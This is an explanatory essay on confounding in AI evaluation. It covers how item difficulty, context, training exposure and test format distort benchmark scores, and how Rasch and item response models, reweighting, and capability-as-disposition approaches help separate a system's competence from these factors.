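# Confounding in AI evaluation: separating a system's competence from input difficulty and context

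## What a success depends on, and when a cause becomes a confounder

To evaluate an artificial intelligence (AI) system, evaluators give it tasks, score the results and draw conclusions about what it can do. Each question or task in a test is called an item, and most tests produce a single figure, the share of items on which the system succeeded. That share depends on the system, how hard the items were, what information came with them and whether they appeared in its training data. When two of these causes vary together, an evaluator can mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Statisticians call this confounding, and the cause whose effect is mistaken for the other's is called a confounder.

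*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of how much a score can change for reasons outside the system. An agent (a program that acts in an environment) has to find its way to a reward, and it succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. The testers then add 1,000 easy trials in which the reward is directly in front of it. If the agent passes all of them, its success rate rises from 50% to about 95% (1,050 of 1,100 trials), even though it navigates no better than before.

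### The causes of a success

Competence, or capability, is what a system would do across items of varying difficulty and in varying contexts. Difficulty is how much an item demands. Context is the information a system has at test time beyond the item itself, such as instructions, worked examples, files or tool results. Training exposure is whether the item, or something close to it, appeared in the system's training data. Chance accounts for much of the remaining variation in success. Language models usually draw each word at random from a weighted list, so the same model can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next.

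A causal diagram shows causes and effects, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For a single attempt at a single item, each of these five causes has an arrow to the outcome. Training exposure also has an arrow to competence, because models gain competence through training. Its direct arrow to the outcome represents memorisation, since a model that has memorised an answer can pass the item without the competence the item is meant to test. The way people build and run the test can add more arrows. An evaluator who attaches a worked example only to the hard items adds an arrow from difficulty to context. If the builders of a benchmark (a standard set of items) take the easy questions from old textbooks and write the hard ones afresh, they link difficulty to exposure.

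Much of this structure fits into one equation. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, start from classical test theory, an account from the early 20th century in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. They then add terms for the ways in which AI systems depart from it:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed response to item i, θᵢ is the system's underlying capability on that item, and εᵢ is random error. The functions s, r and g are systematic shifts caused by the item's phrasing (x), settings such as the randomness of the model's word choice (h), and context such as the developer's standing instructions (c). The dots stand for further causes, such as training exposure. Unlike random error, the shifts do not average out over repetitions. A badly worded instruction that lowers a system's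 score by five points will have about the same effect every time. Jo and Wilson conclude that the shifts confound the estimate of θᵢ when phrasing, settings or context vary between evaluations. Difficulty has no separate term because θᵢ describes one system on one item, so it already combines competence and difficulty. Separating them requires a further model, such as the Rasch model, in which success depends on ability minus difficulty.

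Some items also give the system a choice, so its tendencies matter as well as its abilities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call these tendencies propensities. In one of their examples, the system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value ($15, against $10 and $5), but a system that is able to calculate this can still choose wrongly by being too cautious or too reckless. Across six families of language models, the researchers predicted behaviour better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

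### When a cause becomes a confounder

Every cause in the diagram contributes to success, but a contributing cause confounds a comparison only if it also varies with the factor under study. Take a comparison of two systems. If both attempt the same items, difficulty affects both scores, but it cannot favour one system by giving it an easier test. Now suppose that two companies each test their own system on their own items. The company determines both which system runs and how hard the items are, so difficulty differs between the systems for reasons that have nothing to do with what they can do. Some invented figures:

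| | Success on easy items | Success on hard items | Items in the company's own test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 40% | 20 easy, 80 hard | 50% |
| System B | 80% | 30% | 80 easy, 20 hard | 70% |

System A is ten points better on easy items and ten points better on hard ones, yet its score is 20 points lower.

In the diagram, a path leads from the system back to the company, on to difficulty, and from there to the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, use the standard name for such a route, a backdoor path: a path between a factor and an outcome that begins with an arrow into the factor. If an analyst holds fixed a set of prior variables that blocks every backdoor path, the comparison is unconfounded, and this formula gives the average effect:

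Σₛ [E(Y | A=1, s) − E(Y | A=0, s)] · pr(s)

Y is the outcome, A is the system, s is the difficulty level and pr(s) is the share of items at that level. The analyst compares the systems within each level, then averages the differences using the same mix of levels for both systems. With the figures above, System A leads by ten points whatever mix the analyst chooses.

Controlling for a variable that correlates with both the factor and the outcome can create bias where there was none. VanderWeele and Shpitser therefore reject the traditional definition in statistics and epidemiology, which counted roughly any such variable as a confounder. Suppose that two departments of a firm have equally hard tasks but use different systems, and that staff can flag a task as a priority before the system receives it. The department with System A flags everything, while the department with System B flags only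 its hard tasks. A comparison over all tasks is fair, but an analyst who keeps only the flagged ones compares A's full mix with B's hardest work. VanderWeele and Shpitser instead define a confounder as a member of some minimal set of prior variables that together remove the confounding, where leaving out any one of them would leave some confounding in place.

Which cause counts as the confounder also depends on the question. *LeakScale* (2026) makes training exposure the factor under study and asks how much it changed a score. In a retrospective analysis of existing results, exposed and unexposed items may also differ in difficulty, format or popularity, and difficulty can then confound the effect of exposure. *LeakScale* guards against this by controlling exposure directly and balancing the groups of items assigned to each exposure condition.

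Testing systems on the same items keeps item difficulty from confounding the comparison between them, but each system's absolute score still depends on how hard the items are. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, grants that a system with 80% on a test is probably better than one with 50%. But if the items were trivially easy, neither system may be any good, and two systems with 99% may differ a great deal in ways the test was too easy to detect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly warns that success on a capability test depends heavily on the particular examples in it.

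### Confounding, interaction and noise

Confounding is easy to confuse with two other reasons why a score can mislead, and Burnell and colleagues give an example of each. They used data from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition first held in 2019 with tasks from research on animal cognition, to examine how 68 agents did on 99 simple tasks of fetching a reward in an open arena. The distance to the reward correlated at 0.66 with whether it lay in front of the agent or behind it, so an agent that failed to reach distant rewards may have failed because they were far away or because it had to turn round. Placing near and far rewards equally often in front and behind would remove this confounding.

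Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Burnell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that drives almost perfectly when visibility is good but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. Bends reduce this car's performance only a little in clear weather but a lot in fog, so no single figure describes their effect.

Their other imaginary car has a similar success rate, but it drives fairly well in any weather and occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. Those crashes are noise, and more trips would let us estimate their rate more precisely. More data of the same kind would not remove confounding, however. Another thousand arena trials with distance still tied to position would only give a more precise wrong answer.

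An unrecorded cause can look like noise. Two of the competition's agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, and had predictable limits elsewhere. Sparklemotion looked largely unpredictable when the researchers plotted its results by reward size and distance, but other plots showed that it did relatively well with rewards on its left and failed with those on its right.

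### Performance and competence

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that, as a consequence, a single success or failure on a test does not establish whether a system has a capacity.

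A model can fail because of the form of the test. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker can follow what another person wrongly believes. A base model, which has not been further trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), following the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf, lists three sources of such failures: extra demands imposed by the task, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the model.

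A success can be just as misleading. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an early finding about BERT, a language model from 2018. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied in part on a shortcut, answering yes if the second sentence used only words from the first. This works on many items but fails on "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", so a test without such pairs would make the model seem to understand sentences better than it did.

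The form of a test can also affect scores across whole benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with a common design, such as the same task structure or score format, correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to test the same concept. What looks like a shared ability may therefore partly be skill with a type of test.

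### Capabilities as dispositions

Cognitive scientists often define competence as internal knowledge, which no score measures directly. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) offer a definition that is easier to test, arguing that a capability is a disposition, a property defined by what would happen under certain conditions. Fragility is the usual example. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even though nothing is striking it, and engineers measure its fragility by finding the force at which it breaks. Similarly, an evaluator measures a capability by finding how the probability of success changes as the task becomes more demanding.

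Voudouris and colleagues write this as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the conditions π (which for them include the demands of the item) and the system's own properties θ. The evaluator holds the system fixed and varies π. For arithmetic, π might include the number of steps, the number of digits and how complex the carrying is. The result is a curve or surface, and a summary might be the largest number of steps at which the system still succeeds with high probability. With this approach, the 1,000 easy navigation trials would add evidence at the easy end of the curve without changing the rest.

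Under this definition, properties of the system and of its situation must jointly cause the behaviour, dispositions come in degrees, and two systems are comparable even if they never faced identical conditions. The definition does not require an account of the mechanism, just as an engineer can measure the force needed to break a glass without explaining why glass breaks.

By this standard, Voudouris and colleagues consider an ordinary benchmark score hardly a measurement. They compare it to testing the temperature of a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including marked tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight respond, so the temperature is reported as "62.5%". This figure tends to rise with heat, but it also depends on which indicators were available. They extend the criticism to statistical models that infer difficulty only from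 the tested systems' results.

Proponents of the glass analogy concede that it has a weak point. Engineers know that force breaks a glass, but nobody has a mature theory of which features of a task make it hard for an AI system. They reply that early thermometry also made progress with wrong theories of heat, because researchers stated their assumptions and could correct them. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) defends a rival approach, in which a test gains its meaning from a theory of how a capability relates to other capabilities and to observable results. The disagreement probably matters little for arithmetic, where an evaluator can count steps and digits, but more for something as broad as "reasoning", where it is unclear what to vary.

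An experiment can also vary what the system receives. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines capability on a task as the probability of success when the experimenter sets the state of the task's prerequisites. The experimenter supplies correct intermediate results, corrupted ones, or none. If a model fails when given no intermediate results but succeeds when given correct ones, the earlier steps probably caused the failure.

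### Naming the thing under test

To hold a system fixed, an evaluator has to say what the system is. It could be, for example, the model (the trained network alone), the model with its harness (the software that builds its prompts, runs its tools and decides when it stops), or the whole product with its safety filters. In Voudouris and colleagues' glass example, a fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile, but a tester who drops the box measures the glass and box together. Likewise, a filtered product may never produce harmful text that the model inside it could write.

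Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define a model as only the mathematical function that takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to each possible next one. They treat the software that splits text into tokens, the method of choosing a token from the scores, the filters and any inserted prompts as background conditions. Their reason is that evaluators already vary these things while speaking of the same model. This definition suits research on models, but a buyer or a regulator will often need to know about the whole product.

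The causal diagram depends on whether we are evaluating the model or the whole product. Suppose a harness gives a model a calculator, and together they multiply two ten-digit numbers correctly. The calculator is part of the system's competence if we are evaluating the product, but if we are evaluating the model, it is context, and the success is poor evidence that the model can multiply. If two companies each test their model in their own harness, the harness is a confounder for any claim about the models, but not for a claim about the products, because it is part of what each company built.

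An evaluation can also test people along with the AI system. In an uplift study, a group attempts something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer system, with an AI system's help. Voudouris and colleagues expect the outcome to depend more on the group's size, motivation and knowledge of how to get round safeguards than on the AI system. An attempt may therefore fail because the group is weak, even if the AI system is capable.

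## Why a success rate alone does not reveal competence

An able system tested on hard items and a weak system tested on easy items could both have a success rate of 73%. Georg Rasch, a Danish statistician, faced the same ambiguity when he tried to measure how much individual pupils had improved after moving to special classes for reading difficulties. The pupils took different tests before and after the move, as Briggs recounts in *The Rasch Model Paradigm*, so a change in score could reflect a change in the pupil's ability or a difference in the tests' difficulty. The model Rasch published in 1960 is the simplest in item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that give the probability of success as a function of ability and difficulty.

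### Only differences count

In the Rasch model, a system with ability θ passes an item of difficulty b with this probability:

P(success) = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 27% for −1, 50% for 0, 73% for 1 and 88% for 2, so a system has an even chance of success on an item whose difficulty equals its ability. Solving the formula for θ − b gives the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure.

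One success rate therefore gives one equation with two unknowns. Briggs shows three solutions for log-odds of 1.5, a success rate of about 82%: an ability of 2.0 with a difficulty of 0.5, 3.5 with 2.0, or 0.5 with −1.0. Testing more systems on more items does not remove the ambiguity, because adding the same constant c to every ability θ and every difficulty b leaves every prediction unchanged: (θ + c) − (b + c) = θ − b. The data identify only the differences. The zero point is a convention, as on the Celsius scale, and analysts usually fix it by setting either the average difficulty or the average ability to zero.

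Suppose that System A passes 73% of items with difficulty −1, and System B passes 50% of items with difficulty +1. For A, θ + 1 = 1, so its ability θ is 0. For B, θ − 1 = 0, so its ability is 1. B therefore has the higher ability despite its lower score. The model predicts that if they swapped tests, A would pass 27% of B's items and B would pass 88% of A's.

### Putting separate tests on one scale

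That calculation assumed both tests were already on one scale. Suppose instead that two companies each set the zero at the average difficulty of their own test. Both tests then have a difficulty of 0, A's ability is 1 and B's is 0, and A ranks above B instead of below. If the tests share no items and no system has taken both, an analyst can add one constant to every ability and difficulty in the first test, and a different constant to those in the second, without changing any predicted success rate, so even unlimited data of this kind would not show which system is more able.

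Shared items remove this freedom, because difficulty cancels when two systems attempt the same item:

(θ_B − b) − (θ_A − b) = θ_B − θ_A

If A and B attempt the same items, and A passes 27% while B passes 50%, their log-odds of passing are about −1 and 0. B leads by about 1 log-odds unit, which we can calculate without knowing how hard the items were.

A system that takes both tests works equally well as a link. Suppose System C passes 88% of A's items and 50% of B's. Its log-odds are 2 and 0, so B's items are 2 units harder. A's ability is 1 unit above the difficulty of its own items, while B's ability equals the difficulty of its items. B is therefore 2 units above A's items and again leads A by 1. A chain of shared items and systems can also link tests, although each link adds sampling error.

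Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, used shared systems to add items to existing benchmarks. A language model rewrote old questions into new ones, and the researchers ran systems of known ability on each new question. They then solved for that question's difficulty while keeping the rest of the scale fixed.

Not every system has to take every item. According to *Estimation methods*, in the documentation for the Rasch analysis program Winsteps, missing responses make the estimates less precise but do not bias them if the data fit the model. Evaluators should still not drop results because of how they came out.

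Published results often lack the shared items or systems needed to separate competence from difficulty. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares the scores of 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with those of 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, a version meant to be harder. The newer models tend to score higher, but the two groups have no model in common, and we cannot tell from the averages whether the newer models are more capable or had seen more of the questions in training. The paper proposes publishing the result for every item and offers OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. With such records, analysts can look for items and systems that two sets of results share. If there are none, they need a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the systems'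 results, such as how long people take to answer each item.

### A benchmark as a mix of difficulties

Even when every system takes the same test, its score depends on how the test's builders spread the items from easy to hard. Sun and colleagues describe each system by a curve s(z), its chance of success on items of difficulty z, where z runs from 0 to 1. The score on a benchmark of n items is the average height of this curve at the items' difficulties:

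S = (1/n) · Σᵢ s(zᵢ)

A benchmark with mostly easy items therefore reports mostly the easy end of the curve. If a user cares about a different mix, the benchmark's verdict on two systems may be wrong for that user, and Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong:

|D_benchmark − D_target| ≤ L · W

D is one system's lead over the other, under either the benchmark's or the target's mix of item difficulties. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance that items would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one mix into the other. L is the fastest rate at which the lead changes with difficulty. If the lead under the target mix is larger than L · W, the benchmark must rank the two systems in the same order as the target.

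For MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, W is 0.164 when the target mix has items spread evenly over the whole range. If one system's lead over another never changes by more than 5 percentage points across a tenth of the range, L is 0.5, and the lead measured on the benchmark can be off by up to about 8 points. In practice, an evaluator rarely knows L and has to estimate it from results on individual items.

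Sun and colleagues calculated W for 25 popular benchmarks in seven fields, including mathematics, coding and medicine. They estimated difficulty for most of them by running 12 language models up to 32 times on each item and fitting a Rasch model. Ten benchmarks were at least 0.10 from a uniform mix. ScienceQA, a set of more than 4,000 science questions, was the furthest at 0.178.

A firm whose customers mostly ask easy questions should test mostly on easy questions. Sun and colleagues agree, and defend a uniform mix of difficulties only as a default for evaluators who have no target in mind. Suppose we know one system's average lead over the whole range of difficulty, but not where in the range the lead lies. They prove that the uniform mix is then the only one under which the measured lead cannot fall below that average. Any other mix gives some part of the range less weight, and the lead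 might be concentrated there.

The result also depends on the scale used to measure difficulty. Items evenly spaced in log-odds are not evenly spaced in failure rate, so a mix can be uniform on one scale but not the other. I therefore take the count of ten to mean that many benchmarks weight some difficulties heavily, which is a fault only if those difficulties are the wrong ones for the benchmark's purpose.

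Gaps in a benchmark's mix of difficulties can also hide improvement, because a system may improve at a level where the benchmark has no items. In eight of the 25 benchmarks, the largest gap covered at least a tenth of the range. HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, had a gap of 0.165. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement no wider than the largest gap can go undetected however often the evaluator repeats the test. This worst case assumes that the system improves only inside the gap. Under the Rasch model, which they used to estimate the difficulties, greater ability raises success at every level, so some of the improvement would show.

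### When the ranking depends on the mix

Reweighting the results to a common mix is enough to compare two systems when one of them is better at every level of difficulty. Sometimes neither is. Some more invented figures:

| | Success on easy items | Success on hard items | Score if 90% of items are easy | Score if 50% are easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 62.5% |
| System Y | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |

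X leads on the first test and Y on the second, although neither system changed and both took the same items each time. They tie when exactly 80% of the items are easy. Which system is better therefore depends on the share of easy items, and in real use that share also depends on which tasks people choose to bring.

The Rasch model cannot produce these figures. Under it, every system's log-odds must fall by the same amount from the easy items to the hard ones, equal to the difference in difficulty, but X's fall by about 3.8 and Y's by 2.2. A common extension, the two-parameter model, gives each item a discrimination a, which sets how sharply success rises with ability, so the log-odds become a(θ − b). The gap between two systems can then vary in size from item to item, but as long as every a is positive, the same system leads on every item. This model therefore cannot fit X and Y either, and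 describing them takes at least two abilities, perhaps reliability on routine work and skill at long problems.

AI evaluators can test whether a single scale of ability and difficulty fits the results more directly than examiners of people can. A person remembers a question after the first attempt, but a model without memory between attempts can take the same item a hundred times, each time afresh. Stanford University's *Models*, a chapter of the textbook *AI Measurement Science* by Truong and Koyejo (2025), bases its test on such repeated attempts. The analyst estimates each system's success rate on each item, then looks for a single rising curve that gives all the rates as a function of ability minus difficulty. If no such curve exists, the analyst can rank the systems only if they keep the same order on every item, and even then the distances between them have no meaning.

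Broken items can also cause reversals. If the answer key is wrong, more capable systems will tend to fail the item. The Stanford University chapter describes a search of nine benchmarks for such items, which flagged questions whose results conflicted with the rest of the test. Human experts confirmed faults in up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions. An analyst should inspect flagged items before deleting them, because the same pattern can appear when an item tests a separate skill, and deleting enough items can make almost any data fit.

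However, a good fit to the Rasch model does not show what θ measures. If systems differ mainly in how much of a coding benchmark they have memorised, their results may fit the model very well, with θ measuring memorisation.

### How much one success should change a belief

An easy item is also weak evidence. Suppose, as a simplification, that a system is either competent or not and that we start by thinking the two equally likely. It then passes an item that 95% of competent systems and 90% of incompetent ones pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is competent becomes:

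0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

Success on the easy item is almost no evidence of competence. Suppose instead that 70% of competent systems and 10% of incompetent ones pass an item. If a system was equally likely to be competent or incompetent beforehand, one success raises the probability that it is competent to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10), or about 88%. It would take about 36 independent successes on items like the easy one to provide as much evidence.

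On an easy item, a failure can be more informative than a success. Failing the first item would lower the probability that a system is competent from 50% to 33%, because incompetent systems fail it twice as often as competent ones (10% versus 5%).

The Rasch model, which treats ability as a matter of degree, leads to a similar result. Stanford University's *Efficiency*, another chapter of the textbook, measures how much one response reveals about ability by P(1 − P), where P is the system's chance of success. This value is highest, at 0.25, when P is 50%. When P is 99%, it is about 0.01, so 25 such items reveal about as much as one item at 50%. Adaptive tests therefore select each next item to bring the system's chance of success as close as possible to 50%.

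### When behaviour is evidence of a capability

An evaluator who uses Bayes' rule to infer competence from success needs to know how often incompetent systems succeed, and critics of behavioural testing doubt that evaluators know this. People readily see understanding in machines, as they did with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The linguists Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text lacks symbol grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to, and the psychologist Gary Marcus made a related argument about neural networks in 2018. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, reads both arguments as following the rule that behaviour is no evidence of a general cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the system could have it.

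Rushing argues that this rule leads to absurd beliefs. He writes H for the ability, E for passing the test and A for the theoretical feature, such as symbol grounding, and gives the rule four parts:

- Pr(H | E) = Pr(H): passing, taken alone, changes nothing.
- Pr(H | E, A) > Pr(H | A): if the feature is present, passing supports the ability.
- Pr(H | not E, not A) < Pr(H | not A): if the feature is absent, failing counts against the ability.
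- Pr(H | E, A) > Pr(H | E): the feature strengthens the evidence from a pass.

Together these imply Pr(A | not E) > Pr(A | E), so the feature is more likely to be present if the system fails the test than if it passes.

Suppose that a system with the feature has a 90% chance of having the ability if it passes and 70% if it fails, while a system without the feature has a 30% chance if it passes and 10% if it fails. Passing raises the chance by 20 points in either case, so the overall chance can stay at 50% whatever the result only if a pass makes the feature itself less likely. With these numbers, the probability of the feature must be one third after a pass and two thirds after a failure. As Rushing puts it, this logic implies that a trash can becomes more likely to have symbol grounding when it fails to answer our questions.

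Rushing finds a milder rule in work by the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick. It allows behaviour to count as very weak evidence until we understand the mechanism. He replies that this rule leads to the same absurdity in most cases, and that its defenders can avoid it only by holding that the sophisticated behaviour is very common.

A language model trained on vast amounts of human writing will very probably produce fluent text whether or not it understands anything, so it seems reasonable to treat fluency as little evidence of understanding. Fluency is like a test item so easy that 90% of incompetent systems pass it. People go wrong when they discount every behaviour in this way, including those that an incompetent system would rarely produce.

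Rushing proposes weighing behaviour by the rival causal accounts of how a system might have produced it. Suppose the item that competent systems pass 70% of the time might have a shortcut. Incompetent systems pass it 10% of the time without the shortcut and 60% of the time with it. An evaluator who thinks the two accounts equally likely should use the average, 35%, as the pass rate for incompetent systems. A success then raises the probability of competence from 50% to 67%, well short of the 88% it would reach if there were no shortcut. The success also raises the probability that there is a shortcut, from 50% to about 62%. Rushing stresses that when a system behaves in a way our theories did not predict, we should change our minds about the theories as well as about the system.

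Much of the dispute is about whether a system understands, which is a claim about what goes on inside it. If competence means only what a system would do across varied items and contexts, its behaviour on those items is direct evidence of competence. People can then still disagree about how far success on tested items extends to untested ones, and rival explanations of what caused the success also imply different answers to that question.

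### What each theory of capability assumes

The Rasch model is one of several theories that turn results into claims about ability. Jo and Wilson compare these theories and stress that the scores they produce mean different things and are not interchangeable.

| Theory | What ability means | What the analyst assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test theory | The average true score on the test's questions | Errors average zero and do not depend on the true score, and every item is equally informative |
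| Item response theory | A position on a scale, relative to the items | A small number of abilities drives success, and responses are independent once we know them |
| Cognitive diagnostic model | The set of skills that the system has mastered | The analyst knows which skills each item needs |
| Bayesian network skill model | A set of skills, some of which depend on others | The analyst also knows how the skills depend on one another |

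Classical test theory makes the fewest assumptions about the data, but its measure of ability changes whenever the questions change, which is why System A outscored the more capable System B. Item response theory corrects for this if its assumptions hold. An evaluator who reports only an average as a measure of underlying ability is already relying on some of those assumptions. Among models in which success depends on ability minus difficulty, the Rasch model is the only one in which the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability in the results. In the others, it also matters which items the system got right.

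The two skill-mastery models replace the single scale with separate skills. In Jo and Wilson's example, the question "3 + 4 − 1" needs both addition and subtraction. A system with both skills passes, apart from a small chance of a slip, and a system that lacks either can pass only by guessing or using a shortcut. The analyst has to decide whether an item needs all of its listed skills or whether any one of them is enough. These models suit tests that mix several kinds of work, but a wrong list of skills leads to wrong conclusions.

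Jo and Wilson applied all four theories to the results of seven small open models on eight tasks. One Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its IRT ability estimate was higher on the first because those items were harder. The skill-mastery models gave different estimates of social reasoning. The diagnostic model could attribute poor movie recommendations only to a lack of social reasoning. The network model also included world knowledge and attributed the poor recommendations to a lack of that knowledge instead, so its estimates of social reasoning were much higher.

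None of the four, in its original form, allows for the systematic shifts in Jo and Wilson's equation, which added terms for phrasing, settings and context to the true score. Jo and Wilson make the same kind of addition to each theory. For IRT with one ability, keeping only the term for phrasing, it becomes:

φᵢ = σ(θ − bᵢ) + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

The symbols are those of the original equation, and the phrasing term s(xᵢ) creates another identification problem. If a system scores lower than expected, it may have less ability, the item may be harder, or the phrasing may have put it off, and the results fit all three explanations. The assumption that makes ability identifiable is that the shifts average zero over the natural ways of phrasing each question:

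E[s(xᵢ)] = 0

The assumption that a benchmark's phrasing favors no system can be false, whereas fixing the zero of the ability scale is a harmless convention. Benchmark builders usually write each question in one way, and the same people or procedure write all of them, so a style that suits one system can raise its score on every item. Testing several phrasings of each question helps if they resemble the ones people would naturally use, but Jo and Wilson point out that nobody knows exactly what that range is. Evaluators need to make similar assumptions about settings and context, or hold them fixed and limit the claim about ability to those conditions.

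## Measuring difficulty without using the system's own results

The Rasch model estimates difficulty from the same passes and failures that it uses to estimate ability. To explain why a system failed, an evaluator needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on those results. The three main options are timing skilled people on the item, rating its text against a written rubric, and counting a structural feature such as digits or steps.

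| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates across systems | Passes and failures of many systems | One difficulty per item, in log-odds | Changes with the pool of systems; gives nothing for an untested item |
| Human time | Timed attempts by skilled people | Minutes or hours | Depends on what those people already know; a long task may be simple |
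| Rubric | The item's text and a description of each level | A level for each kind of demand | The rater may be wrong; demands often rise together |
| Structural parameter | A count of digits, steps or puzzle pieces | A number | Works within one family of tasks; one count may change several demands |

### The circularity objection

Voudouris and colleagues argue that IRT is circular when analysts infer difficulty entirely from results. An item counts as hard because systems fail it, and a system counts as able because it passes items that others fail. A high difficulty b summarises the failures without explaining them. Two items with the same b may be hard for unrelated reasons, and analysts cannot use b to work out how to write a third item of the same difficulty. They also cannot estimate b for a task that is too dangerous to run, such as an attack on real infrastructure.

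Estimating an item's difficulty b from other systems removes the most literal form of the circularity, but b still depends on which systems are used. If the Rasch model held exactly, changing the pool would only move the zero point, because the difficulty gap between two items would be the same for every system. When systems have different strengths, that gap can differ between them. Suppose one item needs long multiplication and another an obscure historical fact. Small models trained heavily on mathematics pass the multiplication item 88% of the time and the history item 50%, so for them history is 2 log-odds units harder. Large models with broad knowledge have the opposite rates, so for them multiplication is 2 units harder. Which item gets the higher estimate of b depends on how many models of each kind are in the pool.

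Pools of AI systems also change much faster than human populations. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities behind many scores. One group found three such abilities in language models, and a few months later another group found only one, most likely because it had sampled different models.

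Voudouris and colleagues do not think that every use of IRT has this fault. In research on human working memory, a theory predicts which lists will be hard to recall before anyone takes the test, and the statistical model then sharpens the measurement. They name one version of IRT that builds in such predictions, the linear logistic test model, which dates from 1973. It calculates an item's difficulty from features that the analyst has recorded in advance:

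bᵢ = η₀ + Σₖ qᵢₖ · ηₖ

Here qᵢₖ is the amount of feature k in item i, ηₖ is how much each unit of that feature adds to difficulty, and η₀ is a constant. The chance of success is still σ(θ − bᵢ). Suppose that for arithmetic the constant is −4, each digit adds 0.5 and each step adds 1. An item with four digits and two steps has a difficulty of 0, and an item with six digits and three steps has a difficulty of 2. A system with an ability of 1 should pass the first item 73% of the time and the second 27%, even if nobody has tested any system on the second item.

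This only partly answers the charge of circularity. The analyst fixes the features in advance but estimates their weights from results, so the weights can change with the pool. The model also gives each system a single ability and applies the same weights to all of them, which would be wrong for a system with a calculator, since extra digits don't make an item harder for it. The main gain is that the theory can now be tested. If digits and steps are not what makes these items hard, the predictions for new items will be wrong, whereas a separately estimated b for each item can fit any pattern of failures.

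### When a puzzle grows

An evaluator can also plot success against a structural parameter without using weights. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, did this with four puzzles of adjustable size. The researchers compared reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they could have written more. The researchers concluded that the models had reached a limit in their ability to reason.

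One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves: 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for 15. A bigger puzzle therefore needs a much longer answer as well as more planning. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, its chance of a perfect answer is 97% with five disks, 36% with ten and almost zero with 15. Its score falls even though it is just as good at choosing each move.

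In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) made the related objection that the longest answers did not fit within the models' output limits. When he instead asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models reportedly did well. He also pointed out a problem with another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the test counted the models' answers to those instances as failures.

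The unsolvable instances are plainly a fault in the test, but the argument about output limits is weaker. Models were already failing at around ten disks, where a solution takes about 10,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens per move, well below the 64,000 that the researchers allowed. Asking for a program also changes the task, because many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi and a model can recall one without working through the puzzle. Solution length cannot fully explain the failures either, since one model in the original tests was nearly perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few examples of River Crossing in training, which would make familiarity another confounder.

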